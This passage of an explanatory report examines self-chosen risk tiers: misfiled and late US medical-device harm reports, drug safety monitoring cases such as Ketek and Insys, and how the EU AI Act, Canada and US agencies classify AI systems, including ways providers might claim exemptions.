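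By April 2025, FDA had taken some safety action on 36 of them (69%). It added new warnings or precautions for 33 and a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label, for six. Two left the market for safety reasons. Among the 36 drugs, the median time from approval to the first action was 2.2 years, and three-quarters had their first action within 3.8 years. The first injuries came before FDA acted, and doctors kept prescribing without the warning in the meantime.

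Mooghali and colleagues had no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval, so the 69% does not measure how much risk accelerated approval adds. Fan, Chan and colleagues found the same percentage among 214 drugs for rare diseases in *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (2022), but they used a broader definition of a safety event. Their figure is also not an independent benchmark, because 45 of the 52 cancer drugs had rare-disease status too.

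A high number of safety actions can reflect dangerous drugs or careful monitoring. FDA had told the makers of 13 of the 52 cancer drugs to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies, and 12 of those 13 drugs (92%) later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39 (62%). Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active study helps reveal harm. However, the groups are small, and FDA may also have asked for the analyses for drugs it already expected to cause harm. Still, the result fits PRAC's view that a required study can answer questions that spontaneous reports cannot.

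Five years of extra monitoring would have covered most of the first safety actions on these cancer drugs, but severe events can take longer. Fan and colleagues recorded a severe event, such as a new or strengthened boxed warning or a suspension, for 31 of their 214 drugs. The first severe event for each drug came after an average of 4.0 years (standard deviation 3.9). If the delays followed an exponential distribution, which has a similar spread, about 29% would have exceeded five years.

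Some dangers emerge much later still. Eight of the Spanish alerts led to a withdrawal from the market. One of these concerned batches of a stomach medicine that contained a hair-growth drug by mistake, and five concerned medicines that had been on sale for more than 20 years. No time limit based on novelty could have covered those five. Keeping the triangle on every medicine for decades would not be sensible, because it would no longer show which medicines need closer monitoring. Routine screening of all substances is better suited to such cases.

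### What the 2026 reform does to the list

The EU has just replaced the laws behind the scheme. The new regulation and directive appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European network for research on children's medicines. They enter into force on 23 December, and most provisions apply from December 2028. Citeline's *EU Pharma Revision Proposes Changes To Drug Safety Reporting* described the Commission's original proposal as keeping most safety-monitoring rules, with a few significant changes.

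The list may change. Pharma Focus Europe's *EU Council Publishes Final 2026 Pharma Package* (2026) reported that the Council published the final compromise texts in March 2026. The regulation's main articles on drug safety keep EudraVigilance, the companies' periodic safety reports and required safety studies, but they do not provide for a list of medicines under additional monitoring. The safety information that EMA must publish on its web portal does not include such a list either. This suggests that the scheme will not survive in its present form, although the companion directive could still preserve the symbol or something like it. If the triangles disappear, regulators could measure how reporting changes, using medicines that never had a triangle as the comparison group, as Prolia was for Xgeva.

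## Audits and case histories of harm reported in the wrong category

The category of a harm report can determine how soon someone reads it. In the United States, whoever reports a problem with a medical device files it as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. FDA, which regulates devices as well as drugs, routinely reviews every report filed as a death but not every report of an injury or malfunction, according to *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021). The categories therefore work like risk tiers, and the reporter chooses the tier. Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports, according to MedTech Dive's coverage of the study.

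Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have contributed to, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again. They have five working days if the danger calls for urgent action. *The MDR Reporting System Badly Needs Reform* (Shapiro, 2010) describes a review by the US health department's inspector general of FDA's handling of reports from 2003 to 2007. FDA assigned only 10% of malfunction reports to an analyst. Analysts read fewer than a third of those within 30 days and fewer than half within 60. They read 6% of the urgent reports within five days of receipt in 2007 and fewer than 1% in the four years before.

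Some malfunction reports describe harm, which undermines the case for ending them made by Shapiro, a lawyer for the device industry. He concluded that FDA should stop collecting the reports because it left most of them unread and they cost manufacturers a great deal.

### Patient deaths in other categories

The 2021 study tested this on MAUDE, FDA's public database of device reports. Language software searched reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired" and flagged 290,141 whose wording suggested a death or serious injury. Reporters had filed 151,145 of these as deaths and 138,996 in other categories. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 of the flagged reports in other categories. In 23% of the sample (95% confidence interval 20% to 25%), the text said the patient had died.

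Applying that share to all 138,996 reports gives about 31,552 deaths filed as an injury, a malfunction or something else, or with no category at all. Adding the 151,145 reports already filed as deaths brings the total to about 182,700, so reporters had filed 17% of the deaths outside the death category. *Medical device-related deaths being 'miscategorized' in key US database, study finds*, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, mistakenly gave this share as 23%. The true number of miscategorized deaths could be higher, because the software could find only the wording its designers had thought of.

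MassDevice's *Study Abbott Edwards may have mislabeled hundreds of patient deaths* describes a narrower search of 10,558 reports about two devices for treating heart valves without open surgery. The researchers looked for words such as "hospice" and "autopsy" as well as "died". For one device, 97 of 392 deaths (25%) had been filed in a category other than death.

FDA disputes that all such reports are in the wrong category. According to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, a report belongs under "death" only if the reporter believes that the device caused the death or may have been a factor in it. If a patient with a mechanical heart pump dies of cancer a week after the pump's alarm fails, "malfunction" may be the right category. Heart pumps accounted for 13% of the reports in the 2021 study, more than any other device, and kidney dialysis fluids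 accounted for almost 9%. Many people who depend on these products are gravely ill, so FDA's objection should be taken seriously.

However, FDA's rules also require a manufacturer to report a death if its cause is unknown, so a manufacturer that has neither the device nor an autopsy result cannot assume that the device played no part. If half of the 31,552 deaths clearly had nothing to do with the device, the other half would still be 9% of all reportable deaths, assuming that every report already filed as a death belonged in that category. A few of those reports do not belong there. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes two reports about a blood glucose monitor that the manufacturer filed as deaths, although the device was not involved according to the reports' own text.

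FDA also says that it reviews all device reports, whatever their category. Madris Kinard, a former FDA official who co-wrote the 2021 study, told MedTech Dive that the agency was receiving about 150,000 a month. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 25,000 hours a month, the work of more than 150 full-time staff. FDA may count a software check or a quick glance as a review, which would reconcile its statement with the researchers' account.

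The FDA could find many of these deaths by running such software on every new report and having a person read those whose text doesn't match their category. Kinard, whose company makes the software used in the study, has a commercial interest in this idea, but it would take little staff time. The 138,996 flagged reports come to about 5,000 a year over the study period, or some 800 hours of reading at ten minutes each. The yearly number would be higher today, but nearly one in four flagged reports would reveal a death.

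### Known problems reported in bulk

FDA deliberately created a lighter reporting tier for some device problems. Under alternative summary reporting, which began in 1997, a manufacturer could ask to send quarterly summaries of a well-known problem with a particular device instead of individual reports. Shuren, writing as head of FDA's device centre in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, said the agency granted 108 exemptions so that its reviewers could concentrate on new and poorly understood risks. Brennan (2019), in *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, also quotes the agency as saying that the exemptions were for specific, well-known events.

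The weakness was that a problem could count as "well-known" regardless of how often it occurred. A surgical stapler that jams in one operation in 100 has the same well-known problem as one that jams in one in 10,000, but it is far more dangerous. Someone reading a quarterly summary can see the difference only by comparing the number of reported jams with the number of operations.

Doctors and researchers could not make that comparison because the summaries did not appear in MAUDE. From 2017, the FDA required a public companion report with the number of events in each quarter. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed that the programme covered devices including surgical staplers, and about 480,000 events in 2017 alone. ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* gives a total of more than 350,000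 apparent breast-implant injuries in the summaries.

FDA ended the programme in 2019 and revoked the exemptions of the last 13 manufacturers, which made dental implants, implanted defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes. It also published the old data, 5.7 million reports by KFF Health News' count and more than 6 million by ICIJ's. FDA began reviewing the safety of staplers soon after the news story, and by October 2021 it had moved them to a class with closer oversight. FDA had been receiving the summaries for years, so a lack of reports does not explain why reclassifying staplers took so long.

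FDA allowed manufacturers to use the programme, so using it was not in itself gaming the rules. But besides reducing paperwork, the programme kept customers and journalists from seeing reports of harm. A company could want an exemption for that reason and still obey every condition.

A successor programme accepts summaries of certain malfunctions, but not of deaths or serious injuries, and publishes them in MAUDE. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study which found that manufacturers had also come to rely more on summary reporting under exemptions that FDA never made public. Of the summary reports, 57% identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. Kenner writes that FDA had said it ended the practice in 2019,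 but Shuren's statement ended only one programme and openly described its successor. The unpublished exemptions are more serious than this discrepancy, because outsiders cannot check whether lighter oversight is justified without knowing which manufacturers receive it.

### Late reports

Late reports can be as damaging as misfiled ones, because patients keep using the device in the meantime. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025) summarises a BMJ study in which Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined more than 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71.0% on time, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The other 15.5% had missing or impossible dates.

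The headline of Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late* combines late and undated reports. Among reports with usable dates, about 16% were late. Among all reports, the late share could be from 13.6%, if every undated report was on time, to about 29%, if all of them were late.

US regulators sort medical devices into three classes, from class I, such as bandages, to class III, such as pacemakers, which receive the closest scrutiny before approval. Yet manufacturers were late with 22.4% of reports about class III devices, compared with 6.9% of those about class I, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025). The researchers could not determine the manufacturers' motives. Class III events may take longer to investigate, although the deadline is the same.

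Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. One of the devices was an infusion pump made by BD. The company told MedTech Dive that after an inspection in March 2020 it reviewed 2 million service records and reported events it found in them, and that these were not customer complaints it had held back. If so, BD's figures got worse because it searched its old records, and a company that never searched would have appeared more punctual.

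Drug manufacturers also report late. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic found in 2015 that manufacturers had missed FDA's 15-day deadline for about 10% of their reports of serious and unexpected side effects over the previous decade. Reports involving a patient's death were more likely to be late.

Few device manufacturers had reason to fear a penalty for late reporting in the years the inspector general examined. FDA analysts rarely acted on late reports and usually just telephoned the manufacturer, according to HealthLeaders Media's *FDA Review of Adverse Events Caused By Medical Devices Is Inadequate* (2009). In 2007, hospitals and nursing homes were late with 39% of the death and injury reports they owed FDA. They had much less to gain from delay than a manufacturer protecting its own product, so much of the lateness probably comes from ordinary disorganisation.

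Other reports never reach FDA. According to the 2021 study, about 32,000 women complained to the manufacturer of Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, between 2002 and 2013, while FDA received 1,023 reports, about 3% of that number. The manufacturer did not necessarily break the rules in the other 97% of cases, because it had to report only serious injuries, deaths and dangerous malfunctions, and many complaints may have concerned milder problems. Determining how many it should have reported would require reading the complaints.

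### A monitor's warning about Ketek

People did notice warning signs in the case of the antibiotic Ketek. FDA wanted more evidence of the drug's safety, including its effects on the liver, before approving it. The manufacturer, Aventis, ran Study 3014, which enrolled more than 24,000 patients through some 1,800 doctors. One doctor in Alabama, Anne Kirkman Campbell, enrolled more than 400 of them and earned a fee for each. A monitor who visited her practice for a contractor later told Congress that the site had looked suspicious and that the contractor had passed its concerns to Aventis. Campbell had invented much of her data, and she went to prison for fraud.

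Aventis submitted the study to FDA and denied knowing that any of the data were fraudulent. David Ross, who had reviewed Ketek's safety for FDA, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007 that the agency's managers had presented the study to an outside advisory committee without mentioning the doubts about its data. FDA approved the drug in 2004, saying it had relied on other evidence, including experience in countries where Ketek was already on sale. In 2007, after reports of severe and sometimes fatal liver injury, the agency withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses.

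Campbell's patients were less than 2% of the total, but a search for rare harm depends heavily on honest reporting at every site. If a drug severely injures the liver of one patient in 10,000, a trial of 24,000 patients has about a 9% chance of recording no cases. If half the sites fail to record such injuries, that chance rises to 30%.

The record supports a different judgement of each party. Campbell acted intentionally. Aventis had a strong incentive to accept a reassuring explanation, but what its managers knew is in dispute. FDA's officials had nothing obvious to gain from keeping the committee uninformed, and the criminal investigation may have made them reluctant to discuss the site in public. The monitor's visit produced a warning, but the warning did not lead to enough scrutiny of the rest of the study.

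### Controls on fast-acting fentanyl

US regulators also have a strict tier for approved drugs with serious risks. Under a 2007 law, FDA can require the manufacturer to run a safety programme called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). Pergolizzi, Gharibo and colleagues (2013), in *Development of Federally Mandated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)*, describe how a REMS came to cover fast-acting fentanyl, a potent opioid that patients absorb through the mouth or nose from lozenges, tablets or sprays. FDA had approved these products only for sudden pain in cancer patients whose bodies were used to opioids, because the same dose can stop another person's breathing.

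From March 2012, doctors, pharmacies, distributors and patients had to enrol in the transmucosal fentanyl programme. Doctors and pharmacists took a course, and patients signed a form saying they understood the risks. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl Prescribing* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) examined what happened next, using 99,601 prescriptions that Medicare's drug plans covered between 2010 and 2014.

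Prescribing fell by 26.7% when the programme began. It then rose by an average of 2.0% a month, a rate that would erase the drop in about 16 months, although most of the rise came after the first year. The number of doctors prescribing the drugs fell and stayed low, so those who remained each wrote more prescriptions. Over the whole period, 72% of prescriptions went to patients with no cancer diagnosis in the same calendar year, and the programme did not clearly change this share.

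The programme did better on the most immediate danger, which was prescribing to patients who weren't used to opioids. Before it began, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients with no recorded sign of opioid tolerance. That share fell by 22.5% in relative terms, to roughly 23%, and kept falling by about 2% a month. The data omit drugs that patients paid for themselves, so some of these patients may have been more tolerant than their records suggested.

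In 2019 Rollman, Heyward and colleagues published an analysis of FDA's own documents in *JAMA*. Manufacturers had sent the agency assessments showing that many patients who were not used to opioids were still receiving the drugs, but the agency left the programme largely unchanged for years. The programme relied on training and signatures, and a doctor willing to ignore the rules could still complete the training and sign.

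Intent has been documented at one manufacturer, Insys, which made the fentanyl spray Subsys. In 2019 a Boston jury convicted its founder and four other former executives of a racketeering conspiracy. They had bribed doctors to prescribe the spray, and company staff had told insurers that patients had cancer when they did not. This was clearly gaming, because a false diagnosis moved a patient into the group for which insurers would pay. This fraud does not explain all the prescribing outside the approved use. American doctors may legally prescribe a drug for an unapproved purpose, and some probably believed it was the best treatment for a patient in severe pain.

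*Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* reports mixed results for similar programmes. The health department's inspector general questioned their effectiveness in 2013. In 2023, 63 drugs or groups of drugs had such a programme.

### Telling gaming from error

Something pushes reporters towards the less serious categories, because random slips cannot explain why they put 17% of deaths elsewhere. Only 13,587 of the 4.4 million reports in the BMJ study of late reporting concerned deaths. If staff had ticked the wrong box at random in 17% of all reports, they would have made about 750,000 mistakes. If even a tenth of those mistakes had wrongly recorded a death, there would have been about 75,000 false deaths, more than five times the number of deaths in the data.

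Reporting a death in the wrong category need not be dishonest. A manufacturer may file a malfunction report before it learns that the patient has died, then forget to change the category. An employee may believe that a very ill patient would have died anyway. Incentives can also lead to wrong categories without anyone lying, if a company hires too few people to follow up complaints or accepts the first explanation that clears its product.

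Totals are often just as ambiguous. Manufacturers' urgent five-day reports fell from 432 in 2003 to 54 in 2007, while their ordinary 30-day reports more than doubled. There may have been fewer emergencies, or manufacturers may have reported emergencies as routine events. Shapiro notes that the inspector general could not determine the reason.

Comparing two reports of the same event would reveal more. US hospitals must report device-related deaths both to FDA and to the manufacturer, which then files its own report. Researchers could match these reports and count how often the hospital chose "death" and the manufacturer chose a milder category, and how often the reverse happened. If one manufacturer chose the milder category far more often than its competitors for similar devices, inspectors would have good reason to read its internal files. Proof of intent usually has to come from such files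 or from witnesses, as it did with Insys.

Ketek and Insys are well known because they ended in criminal convictions, and nobody keeps a similar record of warnings that a company or regulator handled well. Case histories can therefore show how a warning gets lost but not how often, since five notorious failures could come from 20 serious warnings or from 20,000. To measure how often, a regulator would have to take a random sample of the warnings that monitors and reviewers raised in a given year, including false alarms, and trace the response to each one.

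## How AI systems are classified, in law and in practice

The EU's AI Act largely lets the company that develops an AI system choose the system's risk tier, much as US rules let device manufacturers categorize their own harm reports. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems and places few or no duties on most others. The provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it) must manage the system's risks, check its training data, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it.

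Many systems are hard to classify from the Act's wording alone. On 19 May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline, the European Commission published a long set of explanations and examples, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, says organisations covered by the Act had long sought them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. In its guide *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the software vendor Secure Privacy expected a final version by the end of the year.

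### The Act's test, applied to a hiring tool

Suppose a vendor sells a program that reads job applications and scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and recruiters use the scores to decide whom to interview. The Act applies only if the program is an AI system, one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The Act would normally not cover a filter that follows only hand-written rules, such as rejecting anyone without a driving licence. The scoring program counts as an AI system because it has learned from past applications what a promising CV looks like.

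The vendor next checks the list of banned practices. The program would be illegal if it judged interviewees' emotions from their faces or their typing rhythm. The Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's separate guidance on the bans treats recruitment as part of the workplace. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, and according to the Commission, software that judges the tone of a text from its words does not use such data. A program that scored applicants on the tone of their cover letters would therefore be high-risk but not banned.

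An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as diagnostic software, or a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. The hiring program is not high-risk on this basis because it is neither a regulated product nor a safety component of one.

An AI system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the listed uses count. The employment list includes recruiting and selecting people, in particular by targeting job advertisements, filtering applications or evaluating candidates. The scoring program evaluates candidates, so its use is on the list.

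The test depends on the program's intended purpose. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The vendor cannot take the program off the list by proving that its scores are accurate. Having a recruiter make the final decision does not remove it either, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that comes with the high-risk tier.

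Whether a program is on the list can depend on who uses it. A program that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to jobseekers is on the list, but one that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies is not, provided nobody else sees the results. Both programs might do the same calculation, but the agency's version affects which jobs its clients hear about.

### The exemption that providers can claim for themselves

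A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk tier under Article 6(3). The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a standard format.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by tidying the wording of an interview report.
- It looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
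- It prepares for an assessment without making one, for example by finding the employment rules that apply to a vacancy.

A provider that meets one of the conditions can claim the exemption without a separate assessment of how much harm its system might do, even if some risk remains. If it meets none, it cannot qualify by arguing that its product is harmless. Providers also cannot claim the exemption for a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as performance or reliability. The scoring program profiles every applicant, so its vendor cannot claim the exemption.

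Small changes to the product would give a different answer:

| What the program does | Classification | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Judges interviewees' emotions from their faces | Banned | Biometric emotion recognition at work |
| Scores or ranks applicants | High-risk | Influences who advances |
| Writes a job description and chooses the required qualifications | High-risk | Affects who can succeed |
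| Writes a job description from the recruiter's list of qualifications | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Purely logistical |
| Looks for bias in past hiring, using anonymised records | Exempt | People have already made the decisions |
| Looks for unusual hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters | High-risk | Profiles the recruiters |
| Helps an applicant improve a CV | Not a listed use | The applicant controls it |

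The boundary between searching and selecting is less clear. The European Commission's draft exempts a system that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search. It classifies a tool as high-risk if the tool shortlists CVs held by a recruitment agency using criteria that recruiters enter, such as years of experience. But a recruiter who searches the exempt database for people with five years' experience also gets a short list of people. The vendor could add ranked search results and describe them as a convenience. The draft is also inconsistent about why the database is exempt, since it calls the work a narrow procedural task but cites the clause on preparatory tasks.

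The guidelines do block one obvious way of gaming the classification. A vendor might split the scoring program into three modules that extract facts from CVs, compare them with the vacancy and sort the results, then claim that each module performs a narrow task. The Commission would assess the three together, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that coordinate their actions.

A provider that claims the exemption must record its reasoning before it puts the system on the market. The record must describe the system's intended purpose, identify the condition that applies, and explain why the use is on the list and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider also enters the system in a public EU database. National authorities can ask for the record, reclassify the system, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements.

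### General chatbots used for hiring

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because someone could use them for a listed purpose. One answer is that the user chooses how to use the tool. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants may therefore take on the provider's legal duties.

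The European Commission would also hold the chatbot's developer responsible if the developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The intended purpose then includes those uses, and the chatbot counts as high-risk. Terms of service that forbid using it for recruitment are not enough if the advertising shows a recruiter sorting CVs with it.

This makes it harder to sell a hiring tool under another name. But the developer can change the classification by writing clear and consistent limits into all its documents, without changing what the chatbot can do. Employers might keep using it to rank applicants, and the developer might never know.

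### What the 2026 amendment changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the requirements for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

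The delay will have lasting effects because the Act mostly exempts systems that are already on the market when the rules begin. If the vendor first sells its scoring program in November 2027, it can keep selling the program indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to describe later changes as minor.

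Under the regulation, AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance in a product no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The regulation also moved machinery from the Act's main high-risk scheme to the machinery sector's own rules. From 2 December 2026, it banned AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

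The Commission's AI Office will supervise the hiring program if the vendor built it on the vendor's own general-purpose model. If the vendor used another company's model, a national authority will normally supervise it.

The most disputed proposal concerned the public database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to stop registering systems whose providers had claimed the Article 6(3) exemption (Reed Smith, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*). Two data-protection bodies objected: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. They warned that the change would significantly weaken accountability and create an "undesirable incentive for providers to unduly claim exemptions" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

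They won most of the argument. The final regulation keeps the duty to register, which its preamble calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but the entry no longer has to include a summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption or a list of the member states where the system is available. It still gives the system's purpose and the condition the provider relies on. A rejected applicant could therefore find out that a vendor regards its CV software as a narrow procedural tool, but not why. Authorities can still ask for the full reasoning.

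### Sorting general-purpose models by computing power

The Act has a second scheme that classifies general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, by capability rather than use. All providers of these models have to document them and publish a summary of their training data, with somewhat lighter requirements for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

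A model belongs in this upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes it for any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1 models of 2024 fell on both sides of the line. The version with 70 billion parameters learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, just under two-thirds of the threshold. The version with 405 billion parameters learned from slightly more text and used about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold.

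A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. It can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier. The Commission can also place a model trained with less computing power in that tier, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's test results and its number of business users.

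The developer of a very large model therefore has to convince the Commission before it can be exempted, whereas Article 6(3) lets the vendor of a hiring tool exempt itself and wait to see whether an authority objects. The Commission relies on developers to count their own training operations, though outsiders can roughly estimate the number when a developer discloses the model's size and the amount of training data.

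The duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. The 2026 regulation left the threshold at 10^25 operations and kept the Commission's power to change it. A fixed threshold becomes a poorer measure of capability as developers learn to build more capable models with the same number of operations.

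### Canada's score and the US high-impact category

Canada sorts the automated systems that federal departments use to make or support decisions about people. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using such a system. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk answers produce a score, as a percentage of the maximum, and the score determines one of four impact levels:

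| Score | Level | Typical effects of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Reversible and brief |
| 26–50% | II | Likely reversible and short-term |
| 51–75% | III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| 76–100% | IV | Irreversible and perpetual |

At Levels I and II, a system may make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. A Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. Departments publish their completed assessments.

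The measures to reduce risk can lower a system's level. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for them, the tool cuts the risk score by 15%. A system with a risk score of 58% would normally be at Level III, but the deduction lowers its score to about 49%, which is Level II. The department could then let the system make the final decision. A department with 79% of the points would get no deduction. Officials answer the questions about their own system, so a single generous answer near this cutoff could remove the requirement for a human decision. Outside readers can at least see and dispute the published answers, which is harder when a provider's reasoning stays in its files.

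US federal agencies apply stricter rules to a single category of AI, called "high-impact". Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, including their access to employment. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal.

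An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these safeguards for a particular system, but must first determine in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency reports the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, reviews it every year and publishes a summary. A system with a waiver keeps its high-impact label, so a count of high-impact systems can overstate how many have the full set of safeguards. Most agencies also publish an annual inventory of their uses of AI, though the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to.

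The same hiring tool could fall into different risk tiers under the three schemes. Suppose recruiters see its scores but also read every application. In the EU, the tool is high-risk because the scores may influence the decision. In Canada, answering that the tool only assists a human decision-maker lowers its risk score. In the United States, an agency could argue that the scores are not a principal basis for the decision. That argument depends on how recruiters use the scores. If they interview only the people with the top 20 scores, reading the other applications does not affect who gets an interview.

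### What happens when people classify real systems

Much less is known about how providers and agencies apply these rules in practice than about what the rules allow, especially in the EU. The EU's classification rules for listed uses do not apply until December 2027, so there are no exemption claims under them to audit yet.

Before the AI Act was final, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 AI systems used in company functions such as human resources and marketing (*AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, 2023). It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. It found one system that might be banned under the Act. The unclear cases were concentrated in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

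About 19 of the 106 systems would be high-risk if every company resolved its doubts in its own favour, and about 61 would be if every doubtful system were classified as high-risk. The Commission assumed in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk, and even the study's lower figure, about 18%, is above that range.

The sample was not random, so 18% is a poor estimate for the whole market. appliedAI also works with companies that want clear and limited rules, and a high share of unclear cases helps those companies' argument. The final Act and the 2026 guidelines have since answered some of the questions, for example by exempting interview scheduling. The study is more useful for showing that people who knew the draft law well could not classify a large share of ordinary business software.

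It also could not show how often two assessors would disagree about a system that each considered clear. OPTIMON's organisers tested this for clinical trials and found only moderate agreement. The Commission could run a similar test by sending descriptions of 200 AI systems, half of them near a boundary between tiers, to officials in several countries and to providers' lawyers. If the lawyers chose the lighter tier much more often than the officials did, the difference would measure how much self-classification favours providers.

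New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets that description. In *Null Compliance*, by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13.

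The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools gave too little assistance to be covered. The investigators could not tell these groups apart, because an employer that decided the law did not cover its tools did not have to publish anything. The EU's database is meant to avoid this problem, at least for providers that claim the exemption.

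Official inventories contain errors too. In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the AI inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported uses. In a separate review, it found that one of two cybersecurity tools in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory was not AI. Both reviews predate the high-impact category. They suggest that some agencies had trouble listing their systems, which they must do before classifying them. Most of these errors gave the agencies no obvious advantage.

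### Whether providers should choose the tier

The main argument for self-classification is that the provider knows the product best. It knows what data the product uses, which features it plans to add and what its salespeople tell customers. An official would have to ask for this information, then apply guidelines whose chapter on listed uses is more than 140 pages long. If 20,000 systems needed a decision and each took three working days, the work would occupy about 270 officials for a year. The EU postponed its rules partly because national authorities were not ready, so requiring prior approval could have delayed even software that schedules interviews.

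Self-classification also lets a provider correct a mistake quickly, and most products in the lower tier probably belong there. ADAMON's results offer some support for trusting a careful assessment by the people who run a project, although its researchers had no reason to prefer a low class.

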